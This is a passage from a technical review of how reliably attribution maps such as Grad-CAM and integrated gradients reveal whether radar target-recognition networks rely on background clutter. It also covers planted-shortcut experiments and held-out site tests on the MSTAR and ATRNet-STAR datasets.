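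The figure of 6 classes out of 10 is uncertain as well, because on a coarse grid one cell beside the vehicle can contain grass, shadow and part of the vehicle. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing also obtained 77.0% accuracy from shadows alone, so the shadows in their data contained much class information. Some of the apparent reliance on clutter may have been reliance on the shadow, which is a legitimate cue.

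*Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) compares six kinds of map on MSTAR, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SHAP, and concludes that the network's decisions depend on shadows and bright interference spots as well as on the target. In part of the comparison, raters scored each method from 1 to 10 for how valid its explanations seemed. Such scores depend on what the raters expect a recognizer to use.

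### Nine methods on six networks

A more systematic approach is to make many kinds of map for several networks and measure their properties. In *Investigating the saliency of SAR image chips*, Lewis, Scarnati and Parke (2020) made an early comparison with simulated radar images. Bauer and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories made a larger one with the SAMPLE data.

They trained six networks on simulated chips of ten military vehicles and tested them on real chips, where accuracy ranged from 87.3% to 94.0%. The networks varied in size from 0.35 million to 134 million parameters. For 400 chips, the researchers made maps with nine methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and two approximations of Shapley values. Grad-CAM was not among them. They then measured four properties of the maps:

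- Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores a map gives to sets of pixels and the change in the network's output when those pixels are altered.
- Robustness is the stability of the map when the chip changes slightly.
- Complexity describes how widely the importance is spread. A map that concentrates it in a few pixels is easier to read.
- Randomization checks whether the map changes when the researcher asks about a different class.

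No method was best on every measure, and the ranking of the networks depended on the method. Most methods produced less faithful maps for MnasNet, a small network, than for the others, but Input×Gradient produced much more faithful ones. Only the two EfficientNets had faithful maps with deconvolution, which runs the network's operations roughly in reverse, while all six networks had them with feature ablation, which replaces the chip's pixels in 3-by-3 blocks. The plain gradient's maps were among the more concentrated but had low faithfulness for every network.

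Feature ablation may have had an advantage because it measures importance by replacing pixels, much as the faithfulness test does. A high score then partly reflects agreement between two similar procedures. Bauer and colleagues used the default settings throughout, and they recommend using several methods and several measures. Otherwise a researcher could get a favourable result just by choosing one combination.

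Bauer and colleagues also measured where the importance fell. One of their measures, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of a map's *n* highest-scoring pixels that lie inside a region of *n* pixels. On three such measures, VGG16's maps scored clearly higher for the target than for the shadow. The difference was smaller for MnasNet's maps, and they concluded that VGG16 relies more on the target.

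This finding covers only the target and shadow, because the researchers did not score the background separately. Several of their methods also used a black reference, which makes high scores for shadows unlikely. SAMPLE's simulated ground gives a network little to learn, so good scores for the target here don't show that a network trained on real MSTAR chips would also ignore the grass.

Rank-based measures can also miss a cue spread thinly over the ground. In the example of 400 strong vehicle pixels and 14,000 weak ground pixels, relevance rank accuracy for the vehicle would be 100%, although more than half of the total importance lies on the ground. For methods such as integrated gradients, whose values add up to a difference in score, the sum for each region is more informative.

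### Maps sharpened with the radar image

Some researchers regard Grad-CAM's broad patches on radar chips as a defect and have designed sharper maps. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Matching CAM*, object that Grad-CAM gives no clear reason for using the average gradient as a weight, and that its highlights extend well beyond the target. Their method adds the radar image itself to the calculation:

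1. Shrink the chip and enlarge each feature map until both have the same intermediate size.
2. Multiply each feature map by the shrunken chip, pixel by pixel.
3. Add up the resulting maps, using the weights from Grad-CAM or a similar method.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the chip.

The multiplication produces a detailed outline of the vehicle, but much of that detail comes from the radar image. If every feature map had the same value in every cell, the network's features would favor no location, and the heatmap would be a copy of the image. A vehicle pixel with a brightness of 200 would then appear almost seven times as important as a grass pixel with a brightness of 30, and 40 times as important as a shadow pixel with a brightness of 5.

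Feng and colleagues tested the method on an AlexNet that was 98.5% accurate on MSTAR. They measured how much its confidence in the correct class fell when they blacked out the highlighted area, and again when they blacked out everything else. They wanted a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second.

| Method | Loss with highlighted area hidden | Loss with only highlighted area visible |
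|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 49.2% | 58.1% |
| Score-CAM | 99.8% | 61.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 96.5% | 64.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 47.6% | 41.7% |
| XGrad-CAM | 96.3% | 57.6% |
| Self-Matching CAM | 96.8% | 0.2% |

The 0.2% loss of confidence, which seems to show that the network needs almost nothing except what Self-Matching CAM highlights, conflicts with another result from Feng and colleagues. They report that the network trained on whole chips could not classify the masked chips from any of the six methods, so it should have lost far more than 0.2% of its confidence. The AlexNet that Belloni and colleagues tested also did poorly on masked images, recognizing only 33% of vehicles when the background was blacked out.

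The way Feng and colleagues average the losses might explain the discrepancy. They divide each loss by the confidence on the whole chip and allow negative values. If masking raises the confidence on one chip from 1% to 100%, that chip counts as a loss of −9,900%, enough to cancel a 100% loss on each of 99 others. Cui and colleagues avoid this by counting such increases as zero. Their own method is designed to locate the important regions more precisely, but confidence on MSTAR still fell by 42% to 57% when only the area it highlighted was visible.

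Feng and colleagues suspect that their original network had learned "coincident" information unrelated to the target, although the black surroundings could also have caused the failure. If they are right, Self-Matching CAM was misleading about this network, because its maps neatly outlined the vehicle while the network relied on something other than the vehicle.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended Self-Matching CAM to create MS-CAM, described in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*. Grad-CAM gives a feature map the same weight everywhere, so a pattern that matters only on the vehicle is also highlighted where it occurs in the grass. MS-CAM corrects this by first multiplying every cell of a feature map by that cell's own gradient, with negative gradients set to zero. It then multiplies the result by the radar image, as Self-Matching CAM does.

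Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on 3,200 satellite radar images of container ships, bulk carriers, oil tankers and aircraft, and tested it on another 800. They compared six methods by eye on 14 images and preferred MS-CAM because it covered almost the whole target and showed details such as a ship's bow or a tanker's pipes. Grad-CAM highlighted the background in some images. They attribute this to how radar forms images.

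The network may have used the background in those images. Ships are usually surrounded by water and parked aircraft by concrete, so the surroundings could help separate aircraft from the other three classes. Replacing the water around a ship with concrete would test this.

### When covering the target counts as success

Judging an explanation by how well it covers the target assumes that the recognizer uses the target. Suppose a network recognizes a tank by the patch of grass around it. One method highlights the grass, and another highlights the tank. The first map is correct, but a researcher who scores maps by their overlap with the tank will choose the second method. If the researcher then uses that method to test whether a recognizer relies on the target, a highlighted vehicle is weak evidence that it does, because the method was chosen for highlighting vehicles.

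Some measures that don't mention the target have a similar bias. Cui and colleagues multiply the loss of confidence by the highlighted share of the chip, and treat a lower result as better. In their example, one map highlights 63% of a chip and preserves all but 11% of the confidence, while another highlights 8% and loses 30%. The first scores 6.9% and the second 2.4%, so the measure rates the second map as better. They have a good reason to penalize large areas, because a map that highlighted the whole chip would otherwise score perfectly. But if a network used the texture of an entire field, an accurate map would have to highlight a large area, and would score worse for it.

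Bauer and colleagues argue that researchers should not judge a map's quality by where it highlights. Neural networks can behave in ways that experts don't expect, so a map may be valid even when it highlights something an expert considers irrelevant. They propose checking a map's quality first with measures such as faithfulness and robustness, and only then treating the location it highlights as a finding about the network. Klotz and colleagues also found problems with location measures in aerial and satellite images, but they found that faithfulness measures share the weaknesses of methods that hide pixels.

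There is also a reasonable case for the radar methods. Feng and colleagues write that they were "not designing an object extractor". They point out that their method uses the network's feature maps, while an edge detector could outline a vehicle without them. A sharper map can also be useful once other tests have shown that a network relies on the vehicle, because a 4 by 4 grid cannot separate a turret from a hull.

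For the same reason, Feng and colleagues did not compare their maps with simple image processing. That comparison would show how much of the result comes from the network. If simply selecting the chip's brightest pixels did as well as their maps in both blackout tests, the network's features would have added little.

Covering the target is the right criterion when a map is used to locate it. Sun and colleagues also used MS-CAM to locate targets, drawing a box around the largest connected area above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 45% of the map's maximum worked well on their main example, while 30% included too much background, and the best value varied between images. A box that fits the ship succeeds at this task even if the classifier recognized the ship by the water around it.

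## Why can an attribution map mislead about the background?

An attribution map can miss a shortcut by highlighting the vehicle when the network relies on the ground, or give a false alarm by highlighting the ground when the network doesn't rely on it. The conflicting maps of MSTAR networks may contain both errors, but researchers can't tell from the maps because nobody knows for certain which pixels those networks used. Researchers have therefore trained networks on cues they planted, mostly in photographs, and compared the maps with the known answer.

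### Importance follows brightness

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images of 128 by 128 pixels, the size of an MSTAR chip. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, which made it a shortcut. In another, half of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. A third set had no watermarks.

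Each network's score is how often it correctly ranks a random image of one class against a random image of the other. Networks trained on images where the watermark was more common in one class scored 92% on test images with the same imbalance, but 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained with balanced watermarks stayed near 89% on every test, so they had not learned to use the watermark as a clue.

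The maps hardly reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues used five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer. All five gave the watermarked area roughly twice the image's average importance, whichever set the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the network had trained with the shortcut or with balanced watermarks explained only 2% to 3%.

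Some of that importance was probably real, because networks trained without watermarks fell from 90% to 87% when half the test images had one. Clark and colleagues note that a network trained with balanced watermarks may also use those pixels to subtract the watermark from the fur beneath it. A map can therefore correctly mark a region as influencing the score even when the network hasn't learned to use that region as a shortcut.

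The next experiment gives stronger evidence. Clark and colleagues reversed the number coding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, and one version of LRP now assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks. The other two methods still highlighted the watermark, probably because of its sharp edges.

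The bias caused false alarms in these photographs because the watermark was bright. The brightest object in a radar chip is usually the vehicle, so the same bias would favour the vehicle and could hide a network's reliance on dim ground. Clark and colleagues did not test radar images or Grad-CAM, and they used one network design with default settings.

They also planted a cue in the brightness of whole images, which is closer to the differences in ground brightness in MSTAR. They darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this set scored 97% on similar images but 64% when brightness no longer depended on the class. Darkness was as good a clue as brightness, yet four of the five methods gave lightness less importance in darkened images and more in brightened ones, whether or not the network had learned the cue.

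### What a black reference image hides

With a black reference image, integrated gradients multiply by a pixel's brightness, so a dark pixel gets little credit even when its darkness matters.

Suppose a network has learned that one vehicle stands on unusually dark ground. Ordinary ground has a pixel value of 20, this vehicle's ground has a value of 5, and the class score rises by 0.01 for each unit a ground pixel darkens. Each dark pixel therefore raises the score by 15 × 0.01 = 0.15 compared with ordinary ground. But integrated gradients with a black reference give the pixel (5 − 0) × (−0.01) = −0.05. The map shows the pixel as slight evidence against the class, although its darkness raised the score. With ordinary ground as the reference, the result is (5 − 20) × (−0.01) = +0.15, which matches the real effect.

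The values must still add up to the change in the class score, so the credit that a black shadow loses goes to brighter pixels, such as the grass around its edge. A network that recognized a bulldozer from its shadow could then appear to rely on the ground. The same black reference can therefore hide a real shortcut in one chip and suggest a false one in another.

This may also explain the reversed maps of Clark and colleagues. If the coding is reversed but the reference stays at zero, the reference changes from black to white, and bright pixels no longer tend to get larger attributions. Anyone who uses integrated gradients on radar chips should compute the map with at least two references, such as black and the average ground brightness. If the ground's share of the attribution changes a lot between them, the map can't show how much the network uses the ground.

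### Faint scores over a large area

Even when every pixel's score is correct, a heatmap can make the background look unimportant, because faint scores spread over the ground don't stand out but can add up to a large share of the total. For example, if a vehicle covers 1,600 pixels of a 128×128-pixel chip with a score of 1.0 each, and the other 14,784 pixels score 0.1 each, the background's total is 1,478, or 48% of the whole.

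Adding up the scores for each region solves this problem, but many maps show absolute values, which can make noise look like a real cue. If the cue is real and every background score is +0.1, the signed total is 1,478. If the scores are noise, +0.1 or −0.1 at random, they mostly cancel and the signed total is typically within about 12 of zero. With absolute values, the background's share is 48% in both cases. Region totals should therefore use signed scores.

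Another approach is to examine many maps together. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that single heatmaps make it hard to judge cues that overlap in the image, such as background texture and an overall colour cast. It describes SpRAy, a method that groups images by the similarity of their maps, and recommends using maps from deeper layers, where the network may represent such cues separately. On MSTAR, a group of T-62 chips would still be ambiguous, because the tank and its patch of grass always appear together.

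A concentrated map is weaker evidence that a network ignores the background if the network was trained to produce such maps. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, use class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, to check whether a network relies on the background in photographs. They then train the network so that its maps for rare classes resemble smooth, concentrated ones. This raised accuracy on standard tests with rare classes. But each cell of the map can depend on a much larger part of the image, so a network could keep using the background while its map shrinks towards the object.

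### Highlights where the network is blind

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated a further problem with Grad-CAM in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, with a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They modified VGG16 so that its last feature maps were 14 by 14 grids, then permanently set to zero every connection from the lowest nine rows of cells to the next layer. Cells just above the cut still depend on some pixels below it, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network's top five answers still included the right class 87% of the time.

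One test used an image recognizer that could not use part of each image. Each test image showed two objects of the same class, one in the part the recognizer could use and one in the part it could not. Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted much of the unusable part. Those highlights had to be errors, because changing the pixels there could not change the recognizer's answer.

Grad-CAM can understate the background because it applies a single weight, the average gradient, to a whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells, one on grass and one on a vehicle. The network uses only the grass cell, which has a gradient of 0.8 and a value of 2. The vehicle cell has a gradient of 0 and a value of 5. The average gradient is 0.4, so Grad-CAM gives the grass 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the vehicle 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. The vehicle appears two and a half times as important as the grass, although the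 network doesn't use the vehicle cell.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead. In the example, the grass gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the vehicle gets 0 × 5 = 0. The paper proves that HiResCAM highlights only locations the network used, for convolutional networks that end in one fully connected layer. The radar method MS-CAM also multiplies each cell by its own gradient, but it then multiplies the result by the radar image, which favours bright pixels again.

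The error depends on the network's design. Networks such as ResNet average each feature map over the whole grid just before the final layer. The gradient is then the same in every cell, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. AlexNet and VGG16 normally have no such averaging, so their Grad-CAM maps can contain the error. HiResCAM's grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's, and a cell centred on the vehicle can still respond to the grass around it.

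Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analysed a small network with random weights that cannot use the lower half of the image. It has one convolutional layer and one linear layer. They proved that with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score in that half is above zero wherever the image isn't black. The guaranteed minimum grows with the brightness of the patch, so in a radar chip this error would also tend to favour the brighter vehicle over the ground. The proof covers only untrained networks, but their modified VGG16 showed the same behaviour after training.

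### Objects pasted on uninformative scenes

A false alarm is easiest to identify when the background is unrelated to the class. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes used the same range of scenes, and the test scenes did not appear in training. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have relied almost entirely on the shapes, and a map that attributes their predictions to the scene is wrong.

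Domeniconi and colleagues made maps with ten methods on four networks and used the known shapes to check the usual measures for ranking such maps. Average Drop, which measures how much confidence the network loses when only the highlighted area stays visible, agreed least with the maps' true accuracy. In a separate test on ordinary photographs, a meaningless map with a value of 0.5 at almost every pixel scored about as well on Average Drop as real maps. Feng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues judged their radar maps partly by closely related measures, so a good score on those measures is weak evidence that a map is correct.

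In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) used pasted objects in another way, training one network to name the object and another to name the scene in the same pictures. A useful attribution method should give the object more importance in the first network than in the second. They found that some methods were more likely than others to wrongly mark features as important.

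The same design would suit radar. A researcher could paste ten vehicles onto ten kinds of ground in all 100 combinations, then train one network to name the vehicle and another to name the ground. If an attribution method highlights the vehicle for both networks, its maps cannot show that a third network ignores the ground.

### Does the map depend on the network?

In MSTAR images, the target is the bright object in the middle, so even a method that ignored the network could highlight it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared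 its maps with those of a normally trained network.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map after randomization. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result: the signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the bird in the picture remained recognizable after several blocks of layers had been randomized. This method multiplies the gradients by the image, which copies the image's structure into the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

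Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the chosen tasks could have caused some of the failures. Each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A trained network should respond mostly to the digit, and a random network may too, so similar maps from the two needn't mean the method is faulty.

They designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained networks differed clearly from those for the random network.

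Every MSTAR chip has one bright object at its centre, which resembles the case that Yona and Greenfeld warn about. If a map barely changes when the network's weights are randomized, the method may be insensitive to the network, or the trained and randomized networks may both respond to the brightest pixels. Passing this randomization test is also weak evidence that a method shows what the network uses, because Grad-CAM passed it yet highlights regions that a network cannot use.

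### Planted shortcuts and human readers

Some experiments do favour the maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal present, so it had learned the background. The researchers compared 15 kinds of map with an ideal map that gave all importance to the background. On a scale where identical images score 1 and random ones almost 0, 13 kinds scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

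All 15 methods did better, with scores from 0.78 to 0.98, against a second standard that weighted the ideal map by the same method's map of the empty background. This standard is more lenient because it partly compares a method with itself. Still, most of the methods gave the planted background substantial importance.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, a network's answers and one kind of attribution map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. With the plain gradient and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for a network that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that this second network's maps highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended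 it.

A tester checking for background dependence at least knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the tester doesn't know which cue to suspect. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a network as using a cue if adding it changed more than 85% of the network's other answers to the class linked with that cue. For a network to count as clean, that share had to stay below 10% for every cue.

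They then measured how closely maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table compares networks that used the tag with clean networks.

| Method | Hands, tag used | Hands, clean | Knees, tag used | Knees, clean | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
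| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag in networks that used it, but they often highlighted it in clean networks too. For the plain gradient on dogs, the clean network's maps matched the tag slightly better than those of the network that used it. A reader who saw only the high scores for the networks that used the tag would overrate all four methods.

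The methods did worst on the blurred background and could not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew about it. Blur is the planted cue most like a difference in grass texture, since it changes a large area without adding an object.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a second user study with 200 participants and told half of them about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a network that used a shortcut a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been told about shortcuts, while those who saw only the network's answers gave it a median of 4. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been told about shortcuts and had used TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the tester defines in advance. The participants were not radar analysts, who might judge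 a highlighted patch of clutter differently.

### A limit on what a map can prove

Better methods might correct some of these errors, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit for complete and linear methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and a baseline output, and linear if, roughly, its map for a sum of models is the sum of their maps. The proof also requires a moderately rich range of possible models, which neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, using a map to decide how the model behaves near an input, or whether it depends on a spurious feature, may be no better than random guessing.

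As a simplified example, suppose one part of a network's class score depends only on the ground's brightness. That part is 0 for black ground and 5 for the chip's actual ground, which has a brightness of 20. With a black reference, integrated gradients give the ground 5 points in total, whatever the network does at other brightness levels. One network might add 5 points for all realistic ground, so new ground would never change its answer. Another might add 5 points at a brightness of 20 but none when the ground is 3 decibels darker, at a brightness of about 14. Both networks would produce the same map, but only the second would be at risk from new ground in the field.

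An attribution map can also understate the background's importance. If the ground's contribution is 0 at a brightness of both 0 and 20 but −6 at 14, the map gives the ground no importance, although slightly darker ground could change the answer.

The theorem covers integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, but not the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which are not complete. It also doesn't prove that every map of every real network is useless, since a trained network may behave more smoothly than the worst case. The map alone can't establish whether it does, but running the network on images with darker ground can. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on suitable inputs.

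### Using a map to find a suspect

Maps can still contain useful information that people overlook. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a second neural network. They trained 200 networks on simple computer-drawn shapes, 100 with a planted shortcut and 100 without. The second network learned from the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind, then classified heatmaps from the other 60. It was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

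It was right 84% to 90% of the time even on images without the planted cue, as long as the images came from the class linked to that cue. This contradicts the idea that maps reveal nothing unless the cue is visible. Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In one example, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 and a perfect heatmap scored 1.000.

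The method's drawback is that someone must first train many networks, some with the shortcut and some without. A radar team could train one group on ordinary MSTAR chips and another on vehicles pasted over varied ground. But the second group might learn to recognize the effects of pasting instead of the shortcut, so the team would have to rule that out first.

Other methods have also found planted cues. *H-Sets* (2026) scores groups of pixels that act together, using a segmentation tool to form the groups. Although that tool favours whole objects, the method located a decoy patch planted beside handwritten digits. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) trained a network to associate aeroplanes with blue sky. Integrated gradients highlighted both the aeroplane and the sky, while a smoothed variant marked the sky as the important feature. The smoothed variant had also done better in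 separate tests of faithfulness, which was a reason to prefer it regardless of what it highlighted.

The choice of image matters as much as the method. Adebayo and colleagues advise using an image that contains the suspected cue and making the map for the class linked to it. For example, a tester who suspects that a network recognizes the BTR-70 by its grass would map the "BTR-70" score on a chip with that grass, even if the chip shows another vehicle. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on a planted patch and misclassified a test image that lacked it. Grad-CAM could not highlight a patch that wasn't in the image, so the researchers had to trace the error back to the training images.

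A well-known success for attribution maps also depended on a later check. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a network that distinguished horses from cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark. They then checked the data and found that the watermark was unevenly distributed between the classes, which showed that it could serve as a shortcut. The map alone was not enough, because Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings in their own experiment and found that watermarks stand out whether or not a network has learned to use them. If a map highlights a patch of grass in a radar chip, the equivalent check is to change the grass and see whether the network's answer changes.

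## Does recognition survive at a site the model has never seen?

The most direct way to change the ground under a vehicle is to drive it somewhere else and image it again. In a held-out site test, researchers reserve all images from at least one location for testing. The chips are unedited, so each vehicle has its real shadow on the new ground and real echoes between metal and soil, which artificial swaps leave out.

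1. Image the same classes at several sites, with the same radar and viewing angles where possible.
2. Set aside all images from at least one site before any training.
3. Train on the other sites, and use only those sites to choose settings such as the length of training.
4. Run the finished network on the held-out site.
5. Run it also on new images from the training sites, and compare the two scores.

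With enough sites, researchers can repeat the test and hold out a different one each time.

The held-out images must play no part in the recognizer's design. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* points out that researchers know all of MSTAR's test images in advance and can tune their methods to them. The survey proposes test images with secret class labels. A held-out site has the same weakness once a team compares twenty designs on it and keeps the best.

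### Why a random split is no substitute

Many benchmarks hold out a random share of their chips for testing. When the vehicles are parked, as in ATRNet-STAR, most test chips then have near-duplicates in the training set that show the same vehicle on the same ground from the same or a neighbouring direction.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives an idea of how much such chips have in common. They trained networks on one polarization of ATRNet-STAR and tested them on the other three, so nearly every test chip showed the same view as a chip in the training set. SARATR-X reached 84.6% and ConvNeXt 83.1%. A random split is easier still, because its training set contains all four polarizations.

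Researchers can avoid near-duplicates by keeping all chips from one viewing direction together, in either the training set or the test set. The vehicle still sits on the same patch of ground in both sets, however, and only a split by site removes that overlap.

### A civilian precedent with camera traps

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran this test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Each camera's background hardly changes, much like the ground around a parked tank. They picked 20 cameras at random in the American Southwest. Ten supplied training images, nine supplied test images from new locations, and one supplied validation images, used to choose when to stop training.

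To score the network fairly at familiar cameras, they trained it on pictures from even days and tested it on pictures from odd days, so that frames from the same burst would not appear in both sets. The network misclassified 19% of the images from familiar cameras and 41% of those from new ones.

When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap from 22 points to 11, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new locations. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these images, along with pictures from the Serengeti, to study recognition in new regions.

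### What MSTAR's public data lack

A radar version of this test needs the same classes at more than one location. According to Liu and colleagues, the MSTAR collection covered three grasslands, but most of the public images come from one location. The BMP-2 and BTR-70 chips that Ramirez and colleagues examined came from Redstone Arsenal. Holding out that site would leave the model with no images of those two classes to learn from.

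MSTAR does allow tests of other changes. Researchers can hold out a version of a vehicle with different equipment, or a depression angle, although the sets at 30 and 45 degrees lack some of the classes. Liu and colleagues count more than 50 experimental set-ups on MSTAR, including some with simulated noise, occlusion or new backgrounds, but warn that simulations may not match real conditions. For example, many researchers imitate occlusion by setting part of the chip to zero, which looks quite different from a vehicle behind a real tree.

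### Five scenes, two for training

ATRNet-STAR was designed to fill this gap. A drone flew the radar around each scene in regular polygons, at heights of 120 to 400 metres, and imaged the vehicles at four depression angles. Most flights were at night, in light wind and without rain, so the weather varied little. Eight people spent six months collecting the data.

Liu and colleagues define an official scene split, which trains on the two open scenes and tests on the three cluttered ones.

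| Scene | Use | Vehicle types | Step between directions | Radar bands | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandstone | Training | 40 | 30° | X and Ku | 15,360 |
| Bare soil | Training | 11 | 30° | X and Ku | 4,224 |
| Urban | Test | 40 | 5° | X | 41,901 |
| Factory | Test | 40 | 30° | X and Ku | 31,843 |
| Woodland | Test | 11 | 30° | X and Ku | 4,047 |

The sandstone total equals one chip for every combination of 12 directions, 4 depression angles, 2 bands, 4 polarizations and 40 types. Each type therefore has 384 sandstone chips but only 48 viewpoints. The same calculation gives 4,224 chips for woodland, 177 more than the set contains. Annotators could not label some heavily hidden vehicles, so the test set probably leaves out some of the hardest cases.

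Liu's team tested ten classification networks on several official splits, each of which changes one condition between training and testing. The table gives the accuracy of three of the networks. HDANet is a radar network that also learns to segment the image.

| What differs in the test chips | Training chips | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | HDANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 96.0% | 96.4% | 89.1% |
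| Radar band | 27,711 | 88.4% | 89.2% | 79.5% |
| Polarization | 24,361 | 83.1% | 84.6% | 63.1% |
| Depression angle | 24,361 | 43.1% | 39.9% | 32.9% |
| Direction of view | 18,636 | 21.1% | 26.4% | 16.4% |
| Scene | 19,584 | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

Only the scene split tests a network on ground that wasn't in its training images. In the other splits, the test chips come from the same scenes as the training chips, so the network can still use cues in the ground. A high score after a change of radar band, for instance, doesn't show that the network has learned to recognize the vehicle itself.

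HDANet has the lowest score of the three on every split except the scene split, where it has the highest of all ten networks. Its segmentation task may be the reason, since a network that learns to separate the vehicle from the ground has less need to rely on cues from the ground. Two networks that use the phase of the radar signal as well as its brightness have the next highest scores on that split, 29.7% and 26.1%. Liu and colleagues think phase helps separate targets from clutter.

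Woodland was the hardest scene. Seven of the eight networks that use brightness alone scored between 2% and 7% there, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 40 types. Only about 5% of the test chips come from woodland, so these low scores hardly affect the overall results. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, lists poor generalization to changed conditions among the main challenges for radar ATR.

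### The scene split with the vehicle or the ground removed

A low score at a new site doesn't show why the model failed. Shaya therefore combined the scene split with the background-only, target-only and mask-position controls. Each kind of input had its own ConvNeXt networks, trained only on sandstone and bare soil. The percentages are means of three training runs.

| Input | Training scenes | All new scenes | Factory | Urban | Woodland |
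|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8 | 22.8 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Target only | 94.7 | 30.8 | 32.5 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| Mask position only | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 9.0 |

The background-only network identified 63.3% of the masked vehicles under the random split, where the test sites also appear in training. Under the scene split, where the test sites are new, it identified only 6.9%, barely above the 5.2% achievable from the position of the mask alone. Both splits use the same 97,375 chips, so the cue must belong to the particular places or flights. A processing trace that stayed with a vehicle type from site to site would have kept accuracy higher at the new sites.

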